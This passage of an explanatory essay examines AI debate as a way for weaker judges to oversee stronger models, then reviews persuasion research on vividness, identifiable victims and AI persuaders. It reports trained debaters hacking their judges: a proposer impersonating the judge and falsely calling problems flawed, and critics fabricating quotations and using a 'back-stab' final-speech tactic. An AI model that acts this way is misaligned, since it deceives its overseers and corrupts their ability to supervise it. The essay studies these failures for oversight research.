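These judges also had almost no prior opinions, since few people have views about the plot of an obscure story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports experiments with people who did have views. AI debates improved their judgments by 10% overall compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but 4.7% for sceptics, who tended to misjudge the claims at first. Debate moved both groups toward the truth, but it helped less when the truth contradicted their existing beliefs.

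### Could the story debates have revealed obfuscation?

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their questions made such arguments hard to use. The honest debater had the whole story and could search it in well under an hour. If the opponent said that a character never left Earth, the honest debater could quote the passage where the character lands on the moon. The researchers also chose questions on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed. On average, debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story before the judge decided.

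The 2022 formats left even less room for obfuscated arguments, because a writer can't fit a tree of a thousand claims into 500 characters and judges could look at the story themselves.

Judges in the 2023 study reached the wrong verdict in roughly two dozen debates. The researchers found that in 46% of these, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. Only one of the debates was hard for an attentive judge to follow. Better debaters and more patient judges could avoid many of these mistakes, but a better debater still couldn't factor RSA-2048.

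The researchers point out that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies, and that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition, can't be backed up with a few quotations. An experiment to measure how often obfuscation wins would need debaters who had practised building obfuscated arguments, and questions that either depend on such knowledge or resemble the physics puzzles.

### Too many claims to answer

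A debater can also overwhelm an opponent with many claims that are each easy to refute. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this the Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, a creationist known for raising more objections to evolution in a debate than a biologist had time to answer.

Suppose Hanna's advocate makes 20 false claims about the water filter in five minutes. If each claim takes a minute to refute, the filter's advocate can refute only five in the same time, leaving 15 unanswered. Twenty minutes would be enough to refute them all, but extra time does little against obfuscation.

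This makes the gallop easier to prevent. The OpenAI rules allowed two to four supporting claims per argument and limited the whole argument to 250 characters. They also let a single disputed claim decide the debate, so someone who makes 20 false claims gives the opponent 20 chances to win. Judges may punish false claims even without such a rule. In the 2023 debates, they usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to penalise lies heavily.

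Where there are no such rules, the gallop depends on the audience being impressed by the number of claims. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984 with messages containing three or nine arguments. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, report that people who seemed to be judging by a rule of thumb agreed more with the nine-argument messages. Petty and Cacioppo's explanation for such results, in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, is that people judge a message's arguments on their merits when they are willing and able to think about it. Otherwise they rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many arguments there are.

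Other experiments had less consistent results. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people two or six arguments. Six were more persuasive to those who expected to discuss the topic later, but the number made no significant difference to those who didn't, even though they were the group that should have relied on the number. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a later experiment that again compared three arguments with nine, this time of moderate quality. To make some students care about the issue, the experimenters let them vote on their final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement had a significant effect overall.

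Even the finding that attentive people prefer strong arguments is little evidence that they prefer true ones. Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if it mostly produced favourable thoughts in people who read it, so a false argument can count as strong. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) examines this definition.

In the 2022 story debates, where judges were paid to find the truth, Parrish and colleagues found that every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer. Each additional quotation added 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length didn't indicate which answer was right. Three studies in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, by Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, found that arguments also became more persuasive when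 people saw them twice. A debater who keeps restating one good point, as some did in the physics debates, may therefore benefit.

An opponent who is short of time could expose the tactic instead of answering every claim, since one explanation might cast doubt on all 20. Barnes suggested to Filan that monitors, separate from the judges, could watch for suspicious tactics, and that the rules could ban some styles of argument. But Hanna's advocate can make the same accusation against an honest opponent who has 20 good objections, and a judge or monitor who can't check the objections may not know which accusation is fair.

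## What AI systems do when trained to win debates

The human debaters at OpenAI had to think up their dishonest tactics, whereas an AI model can learn tactics through training, because each verdict makes it more likely to reuse those that won. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind described what a model learned this way when it both solved mathematics problems and criticised solutions. They wanted to know whether a critic would reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of giving better answers or criticism.

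### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school contest. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both sides, writing a solution as the proposer and then attacking it as the critic. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout training, then judged whether the final answer was right. It voted eight times on each debate, and the two sides split the reward in proportion to the votes. For example, if six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

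The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker system supervised a stronger one for most of the experiment.

For comparison, the team also trained the model in two other setups, one with the judge but no critic and one with an answer key instead of the judge. In the debates, the team used the answer key only to measure the results.

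| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, or 2.1 of 4.7 points. This difference is small, and the comparison is rough, since the debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, the figure for the judge alone pools three, and the answer key had only one. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but noted that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

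Accuracy after the peak matters more, because someone training a model on questions without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't know when to stop. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the model's scores kept rising, but it levelled off near its highest point when a critic was added.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also declared problems flawed when it couldn't solve them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic took part, the proposer didn't learn to impersonate the judge or critic, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

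An earlier experiment also found that training for debate can help a judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters argued about stories that the judge couldn't see, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained. The judge's accuracy did not improve in this way when models trained to persuade it without an opponent. After training, the debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Khan and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar improvement in accuracy without training, by selecting a model's most persuasive arguments.

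### What the critic learned

In the mathematics debates, the critic also learned to win by writing more. Its critiques grew longer and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap its word count. They report in their summary of the work that accuracy collapsed during those early runs, but they give no figures for the runs, so the size of the length advantage is unknown.

The team tried caps of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, and accuracy was similar under all three. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debates, though the proposer's accuracy didn't drop. A cap also limits good criticism. If a solution fails only in some special case, 150 words may not be enough to explain this to a judge who couldn't have solved the problem. The physics debaters had the same trouble when they tried to expose an ambiguous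 word in 250 characters.

It is less clear that length alone sways people. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, each of the four rhetorical devices, including extra length, moved verdicts an estimated 7 to 11 points toward the side using it, but none of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

Under the word limit, the critic relied on pointing out steps the proposer had skipped, which often convinced the judge, and on quibbling about the wording of the problem, which rarely won a majority of the votes. It also used bold type and capital letters and demanded a verdict against the proposer because of a flaw it called catastrophic.

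The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, which made it easy to sway. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question.

By late in training, the critic behaved the same way whether its prompt asked it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest possible case against the proposer. It often conceded at first but rarely did later, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even if the solution was correct.

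Rewards also overrode instructions to be dishonest, but only for the proposer. The proposer at first obeyed the team's instruction to give wrong answers and sometimes revealed it, writing in one case, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It later ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. A critic told to mislead the weaker judge kept fabricating errors despite training.

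In a separate test, the team used the answer key to reward the critic for classifying solutions correctly. It learned to do this well, so ignorance doesn't explain the critic's problem. When the team rewarded it instead for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

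Another result may explain why tricks are easier to learn. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap between performance on familiar and unseen problems widened a lot for the model trained with the answer key, but only a little for the one trained to please the judge. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. A trick that works on geometry would then also work on algebra, so training would reward it in every debate.

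Confident presentation doesn't always win debates, however. *This House Debates AI* (2026) describes debates between a language model and human experts. Raters generally scored the model higher on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on evidence or originality. The model won only 51.2% of its debates, though its better presentation may have helped.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

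Kenton and colleagues mostly don't mind if the critic lies, because they discard the critic after training and only the proposer's first answer is useful. In their summary, they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must argue the case whether or not the client is guilty. A solution that survives the critic's attack is more likely to be right.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment, published by another team in July 2026, that supports part of this view. That team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on easier mathematics problems, with a much smaller model as judge. The proposer's solutions improved throughout training and ended up more accurate than when it trained with the judge alone. But the judge's verdicts got worse, because the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

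Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse because the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which can persist even when the judge is biased. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones when the critic is calm, but only 20% and 5% when the critic is harsh. The proposer loses most debates against the harsh critic, but a correct solution wins four times as often as a wrong one, so the proposer still has an incentive to be right.

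But the difference has shrunk from 40 points to 15, so the proposer has less to learn from. If the critic won every debate, right and wrong answers would earn the same reward and the proposer would learn nothing. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

The defence also applies only to training the proposer. Someone who uses the debate to make a decision needs an accurate verdict, and in the July experiment the verdicts became less accurate.

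### Answering second and speaking last

Kenton and colleagues believe the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it speaks and can fit its attack to it, while the proposer has to write something that will withstand any attack. They regard this partly as a safeguard, since it makes the proposer's task harder. But the critic also had an advantage in length, and they didn't run debates with the roles reversed, so their results don't separate the effect of role from the effect of length.

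In the longer version of the July experiment's debates, the critic commented on the solution, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke again. The critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then to call it incorrect in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The team called this a back-stab strategy. Wrongful rejections increased more slowly with a stronger judge.

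The team blamed the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and always let it speak last. The critic spoke last in every version they tested, so the experiment doesn't show how much each of these features contributed. Their main graphs also come from a single set of runs. As remedies, they suggested penalizing the critic when the proposer exposes a baseless attack, or having both sides make their closing statements at once.

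In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. It gave 290 verdicts for each pairing. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win between about 128 and 162 of them 95% of the time. In the pairings where the judge favoured the second speaker, that speaker won far more than 162. However, these debaters had not been trained to debate.

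Giving the proposer the last word instead can help a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues let the proposer reply to the critique, their weakened judge's verdicts matched the truth better. The proposer also became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply. The proposer's replies, which contained words in capital letters and accusations against the critic, were no calmer than the critiques.

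### Adding a critic and improving one

If critics learn to cheat, it might be better not to train them. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model acted as judge, scoring each solution paired with each of its critiques. The group imitated the effect of training by selecting the outputs that did best with the judge.

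The method is called best-of-*n* selection. A program draws *n* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one the judge likes most. If the 50 solutions are ranked from 1 (the judge's least favourite) to 50, the chance of ending up with the solution at rank *r* is

(*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*.

Every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* = 1, but the judge's favourite has an 18% chance when *n* = 10, so selection already favours whatever impresses the judge. The same procedure can strengthen the critic by keeping the critiques that hurt the proposer most.

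On programming problems, solutions selected using only the judge won more often but were correct less often. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this. Selecting the most damaging critiques then made almost no further difference, and the same was true on visual puzzles and formal proofs.

Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the formal proofs, where it also increased the proposer's win rate more. Speaking last may have helped the proposer win with wrong proofs, though the experiment doesn't establish this. On programming problems and puzzles, debate did better than giving the proposer the same amount of extra text for its own reasoning, so the benefit there didn't come only from the extra text. The extra reasoning worked better than debate on formal proofs.

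Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion about critics that don't learn. In their preliminary runs, such critics did no better than the judge alone, so the team considers it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. Neither result settles the question, because the DeepMind team gives few details of those runs, and the main Arcadia analysis used only 28 questions and its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. Arcadia Alignment describes its own results as inconclusive on whether improving the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

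Selection could also miss judge hacking that training might produce. It can choose only among responses a model already gives to one question, while training can teach the model a tactic that works on every question. If a critic almost never fabricates quotations, a sample of 50 critiques would rarely include a fabricated one, but over thousands of debates the critic could learn to fabricate them every time.

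The Arcadia critics had another handicap because the researchers turned off the critics' private reasoning to save money. A critic would often report several flaws, work out that they weren't flaws, and only then find a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt the critic.

### When a weak judge benefits from a critic

A critic is useful only if the judge can use what it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model debated and the weaker one judged. The proposer solved a programming or logic problem, and the critic could agree or disagree with the solution. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution in sessions without a critic.

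The judge's score was the average of two scores, one for how well it identified right answers and one for how well it identified wrong ones. Debate raised this average by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which the judge accepted 7 to 10 points less often in the three improved pairs than when the proposer had no critic.

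In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. One of the unsuccessful judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from sessions without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those from sessions with one.

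Hearing more than one speech from each side didn't help judges. Where debate worked, their verdicts after the critic's opening speech matched their verdicts after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from getting a second opinion, and little from the exchange of arguments that is supposed to expose lies.

In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers added mathematics problems and examined what happens when the critic is wrong. One judge's recall, a measure of how often it classified answers correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain some of this drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think the judges probably often accepted the critic's opinion without checking the solution themselves,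 although they were told to check it.

A commenter objected that the averaged score favours a judge who accepts and rejects answers about equally often, so debate might look better only because it makes judges less agreeable. The researchers recalculated the results using plain accuracy, and debate still scored 2.5 to 10.9 points higher in the five combinations of models and subjects where they had found a gain. The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grading assistant than an opponent.

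The second objection limits what we can conclude about debate training from these results. These critics had nothing to gain from misleading the judge, so the judge usually benefited from copying them. If the critic earned a reward for every rejection, as in the DeepMind experiment, a judge that copied it would reject correct answers whenever the critic told it to.

A larger set of AI judges shows similarly uneven results. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates on unfamiliar science, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. Some researchers have suggested juries as a defence against judge hacking, since a trick that fools one judge may not fool another. But groups of three to seven AI judges weren't significantly more accurate after debates than before them. These debaters hadn't been trained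 to fool judges, so the experiment tests only whether juries judge better in general.

### Arguing for what the model already believes

The same experiments found that models are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe. To establish what the four models believed, Carro and colleagues asked each one 300 questions about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They asked every question five times and took the model's most common answer as its belief. They then rephrased the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

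The researchers take the models' greater success when arguing for their own beliefs as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But the judge's own priorities could also explain it. The four models often had the same priorities, such as putting the law before a promise whenever the two conflicted. If the judge, also a language model, shared those priorities, it would favour the same answers whoever argued for them. That would also explain why its verdicts were so consistent.

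The quality of the arguments also counts against the simpler explanation. A second AI judge compared arguments a model had made for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which. It generally found the arguments against the model's belief clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and examples. The models therefore seem to have won more often with arguments that looked worse on their own. The researchers suggest an explanation from human psychology, that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but they doubt it applies to AI models.

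When given a description of a judge who disagreed with them, models often chose to argue for the judge's side instead of the one they believed. Without such a description, they rarely switched. A debater that can choose its side may therefore learn to pick the answer the judge already likes. On a question of value, nobody could detect this by checking an answer key.

None of these studies trained debaters on questions of value. Kenton and colleagues expect that an AI judge would find it much harder on such questions to tell a sound argument from one that only sounds plausible or flatters the judge, because no calculation can settle them.

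### A failed attempt to train the prover and estimator

Only one published study, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), has tested the rules against obfuscation with models in training. Under these rules, an estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. The study used questions about long stories, and the prover had to defend the claim that a certain answer was right. At the end, larger AI models such as GPT-5 mini checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote.

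Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward remained mostly negative and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the story.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't translate into something models can learn through ordinary training. They consider this a structural problem, not just a matter of scale. Their experiment is too limited to show that. The main models had only 1 billion parameters, and the prover received an update only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in 100 rounds. Runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed, but the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

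The experiment was also limited by its AI oracle, the system that checked the final claims. The theory assumes that someone can judge those claims reliably, but Guan and Hou found that rewards based on the oracle's judgments were noisy and only weakly related to whether the answers were correct. A prover that loses for making a true claim can't learn to make true claims, whatever the rules are. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the oracle's labels, while the original rules reward it for limiting the prover's winnings. The experiment therefore shows that this version doesn't work with small models and unreliable feedback, but not what capable models would do under the original rules.

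Guan and Hou's debates also provide little evidence about obfuscation. The debates were short, the claims split into few parts, and Guan and Hou did not measure whether the prover was hiding flaws. A model that can't yet split a claim sensibly is also unlikely to build an argument with an error nobody can find.

### Have trained debaters learned to obfuscate?

So far, trained critics have won debates by answering a solution that the proposer could no longer change, by writing more, by speaking last, and by sounding certain. When they lied, a careful judge could catch them by checking whether the solution contained the words they quoted, or by rereading the question to see whether the proposer had misread it.

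In the strict sense used by Barnes and Christiano, an argument is obfuscated only if even the opponent can't find the flaw. A limited search found no 2026 studies in which trained debaters produced such arguments. That doesn't prove that none exist, and the experiments gave debaters little reason or opportunity to produce such an argument. In the DeepMind debates, a critic had at most 150 words and the judge never followed an argument down through its subclaims. Elasky and colleagues note that the obfuscation problem doesn't directly apply to their format either.

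Training also tends to find the easiest winning tactic first. As long as a critic can win with capital letters and false accusations, it gains little by learning to build a tree of a thousand claims with one hidden error. Obfuscation might appear only after developers have trained judges to resist these cruder tactics. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* leaves open the possibility that stronger models will learn to obfuscate.

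Guan and Hou propose a more direct test, with deep argument trees, deliberately hidden flaws, and some branches that take far more work to check than others. They recommend running it only once the models can learn the ordinary game, because testing a debater that still loses at random can't show whether the rules stop a skilled one from hiding an error.

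## How vivid and abstract messages compare in persuasion experiments

Any debater can use capital letters and dramatic wording, as some trained critics did, but some positions are also easier to describe vividly. Hanna's advocate can describe a six-year-old girl, while the filter's advocate has to describe a risk that falls from three in a million to two. Psychologists have tested for about fifty years whether vividness makes a message more persuasive, and the evidence that it does is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

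### Does vividness persuade?

Researchers usually call a message vivid if it is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. In a typical experiment, some people read a message with a photograph, a personal story or concrete wording, and others read a plainer version that argues for the same thing. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed such experiments in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote this conclusion in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* and revisit the question with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments.

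A meta-analysis combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vividness shifted attitudes in the message's direction by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions to act on it by 0.39. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random reader of the vivid version would be more favourable than a random reader of the plain version in about 59% of pairings, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. Leaving out the most extreme results lowered the effect to 0.17 for attitudes (about 55% of pairings) and 0.22 for intentions.

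Even the lower figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola excluded 30 of 57 eligible articles because they couldn't get the full text or the necessary data. They also dropped studies that reported a non-significant result without the underlying averages, which removes non-significant results more often than significant ones. A test for publication bias fell just short of statistical significance for both outcomes (*p* = 0.07 and 0.09). Blondé and Girandola concluded that such bias was unlikely, but with so few studies the test could easily miss it.

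The results also varied widely between experiments. Chance would explain only about a quarter of that variation, so the average is a poor guide to any single debate. Such variation is common in research on persuasion. A review of 1,149 studies, covering 30 choices a writer might make about a message, found a typical correlation of only about 0.10 between the choice and how persuasive the message was. The option that worked better on average could easily do worse in the next study.

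People may still believe that vividness persuades because vivid messages seem persuasive. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a plain one, even though it didn't change their attitudes any more than the plain one did. Someone who watches Hanna's advocate speak may therefore overestimate how many listeners the speech has persuaded.

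### When vividness helps and when it distracts

To explain the mixed results, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) proposed in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* that vivid details bring more information to mind, and that the effect depends on whether that information is favourable. A vivid description of Hanna's operation might make people picture her recovering or picture the surgery going wrong.

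The meta-analysis partly supports this. Vividness had a larger effect on attitudes in experiments where people had more favourable thoughts about the message, remembered more of it, or read about a pleasant topic, such as a product rather than a disease. But the result for favourable thoughts comes from only six experiments, and the result for memory from only eight.

Vivid details can also distract people from the argument. In an experiment by Frey and Eagly, people who heard a recorded editorial in concrete language agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. Frey and Eagly suggested that the vivid details had kept listeners from following the main point.

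Later researchers proposed that vivid details make a message more persuasive when they support its argument and less persuasive when they are irrelevant to it. For example, describing a man whom the contaminant killed might help the filter's advocate, while describing the laboratory where chemists tested the water might hurt. This is plausible, but Blondé and Girandola found no clear support for it. Across 31 experiments, the effect of vividness was only 0.09 standard deviations larger when the details supported the argument, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.39, which doesn't rule out a substantial benefit.

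A story's effect may also depend on its medium. Shen, Sheer and Li, in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of 0.063 between using a story and persuading people. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed stories did not. Most AI debates so far have been in writing, where Hanna's story would have the least effect.

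Culture may also matter. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* compares emotional and rational appeals across 133 samples from 22 countries. The two worked about equally well in individualistic societies, but emotional appeals did better in collectivistic ones. Nearly four in five of the experiments in Blondé and Girandola's analysis took place in the United States, so their results may understate how well emotional appeals work elsewhere.

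### One named child

The form of vividness closest to Hanna's case is the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to give more to one specific person than to unnamed people in similar need. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) ran the best-known experiments on it in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 in one-dollar bills for completing an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave figures, such as that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children.

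In the first experiment, with 121 participants, people gave Rokia an average of $2.83 and the statistical victims $1.17. Some participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Among them, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims stayed about the same, at $1.26.

A later experiment, with 159 participants, replaced the lesson with the figures. People gave $2.38 when they read only about Rokia, $1.14 when they read only the figures, and $1.43 when they read both. In another experiment, with 165 participants, people who first solved arithmetic problems gave less to the child than people who first answered questions about feelings, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they gave to the statistical victims.

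The condition in which people read about both the child and the figures is the most like a debate. If the result is reliable, the filter's advocate can weaken the appeal of Hanna's story by presenting numbers, but this doesn't make people more enthusiastic about the filter. That would be enough if the $100,000 had to go to one of the two causes. If the person could also keep the money, they might give to neither.

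But the effect may not be reliable. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying the victim and giving (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.10), so identification explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in giving. The correlation was 0.10 when the appeal identified a single victim and −0.09 when it identified a group. One of the largest studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

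Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same comparisons with a method that allows for publication bias. They estimated the correlation at 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They also repeated parts of *Sympathy and callousness*, registering their plans in advance. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, and the 95% confidence interval reached only 0.3%.

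The donations in the replication were hypothetical, whereas the people in Pennsylvania donated cash they had just earned, so the replication doesn't rule out an effect on real donations. Still, the original experiments were small, and the pooled evidence gives little reason to expect an effect as large as the one they found.

A victim's story may arouse emotion without making people more willing to donate. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, pictures and descriptions of a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. One experiment compared a description of a hospital's work with a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer. The letter aroused more emotion, but people who read it were less willing to donate.

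### Eight children for the price of one

Even if naming a victim doesn't increase donations, the filter's advocate still has a problem, because people may not give more when more lives are at stake.

Another replication repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov with 1,835 Americans, up from about 120 participants in the original. Some read about one sick child and others about a group of eight, and in both cases a drug that would save them cost $500,000. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. Naming and picturing the children made no significant difference to the amount, and neither did the number of children. A dollar for the group would have done eight times as much good, so the similar donations are a sign of insensitivity to numbers.

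Each participant saw only one appeal, whereas a debate lets its audience compare both sides. Small and colleagues describe another experiment by Kogut and Ritov, in which people who saw only one appeal gave more to a single named child than to a named group. People who saw both appeals gave similar amounts to each, but fewer of them donated and their average gift was smaller.

Researchers disagree about whether mentioning more victims weakens an appeal or makes no difference. *Helping one or helping many?* pools 95 samples with 13,259 people and finds that larger groups of victims attract less help. *The elusive power of the individual victim* finds that appeals about one victim and appeals about many did equally well, so neither result favours the filter.

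People also seem to respond to proportions more than to totals. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues describe a 1997 finding that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. Later work has raised doubts about how general this preference is. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* points out that being unable to help some people is no reason to do less for those who can be helped.

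Proportions make Hanna's case look strong, since the operation would save one child out of one, while the filter would save five people out of five million. But the filter's advocate can describe the same five lives as a third of the deaths. At three in a million, the contaminant kills an average of 15 of the five million residents, and the filter would reduce that to 10.

The order of questions can help too. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* tests a technique in which people first say how much they would give to help one child, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. This increased willingness to donate in several experiments. A debate could use the same technique by having the person consider one resident of the region before all five.

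### Stories last longer than statistics

The experiments so far mostly measured reactions within minutes. Vividness may matter more later, when people have forgotten part of what they heard. Blondé and Girandola mention one experiment in which vividness affected people's judgments only after a delay.

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured how quickly stories about a single case and statistics summarising many cases lose their influence on people's beliefs. Statistics changed beliefs more at first, but after one day their effect had faded by 73% on average, compared with only 32% for stories. The researchers attribute this gap to selective memory, since people find stories easier to recall.

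A statistic therefore keeps 27% of its effect after a day and a story keeps 68%. To be level with the story by then, the statistic must start out

0.68 / 0.27 ≈ 2.5

times as persuasive. Suppose the figures on the contaminant move a person 20 points toward the filter, and Hanna's story moves the same person 12 points toward the operation. The filter is ahead by 8 points right after the debate. A day later, the figures are worth 5.4 points and the story 8.2, so Hanna is ahead by almost 3 without anyone having said another word.

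These figures cover only one day, so estimating the effect on a decision made a week later requires extrapolation. If forgetting stopped after the first day, the story would still have 68% of its effect and the statistic 27%. If both kept fading at the same daily rate, the story would have about 7% left and the statistic about 0.01%. Forgetting usually slows down over time, so the actual figures probably fall between these extremes. The story keeps a larger share of its effect in both cases, but the effect left after a week could be very small.

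If memory causes the gap, a written record should reduce it. The person could reread both cases just before deciding, or take notes during the debate on the main figures and the reasons for trusting them. The experiment didn't test these remedies, but they take little effort and would also help with the long arguments that honest debaters sometimes need.

People also may not notice a story's influence. In experiments by Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), beliefs formed after false stories were further from what a rational person would conclude than those formed after false numbers, yet people were more confident in the story-based ones. The effect also appeared among people who said the story hadn't influenced them. So asking the person with the $100,000 whether Hanna's story swayed them is a poor way to find out.

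### What AI advocates gain from facts

If vivid stories were the best way to change minds, AI systems that tell stories should be the most persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on a large scale. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. A basic version said only to be as persuasive as possible, and others named a strategy:

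- giving facts and evidence
- telling stories
- moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds
- deep canvassing, which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening to the answers.

Facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. After weighting the results across experiments, the researchers put this advantage at 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the second-best of the eight. Storytelling therefore trailed facts by at least 0.9 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

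The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this. Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims in these conversations also tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. By contrast, the experiments with three or nine written arguments gave inconsistent results on the effect of quantity.

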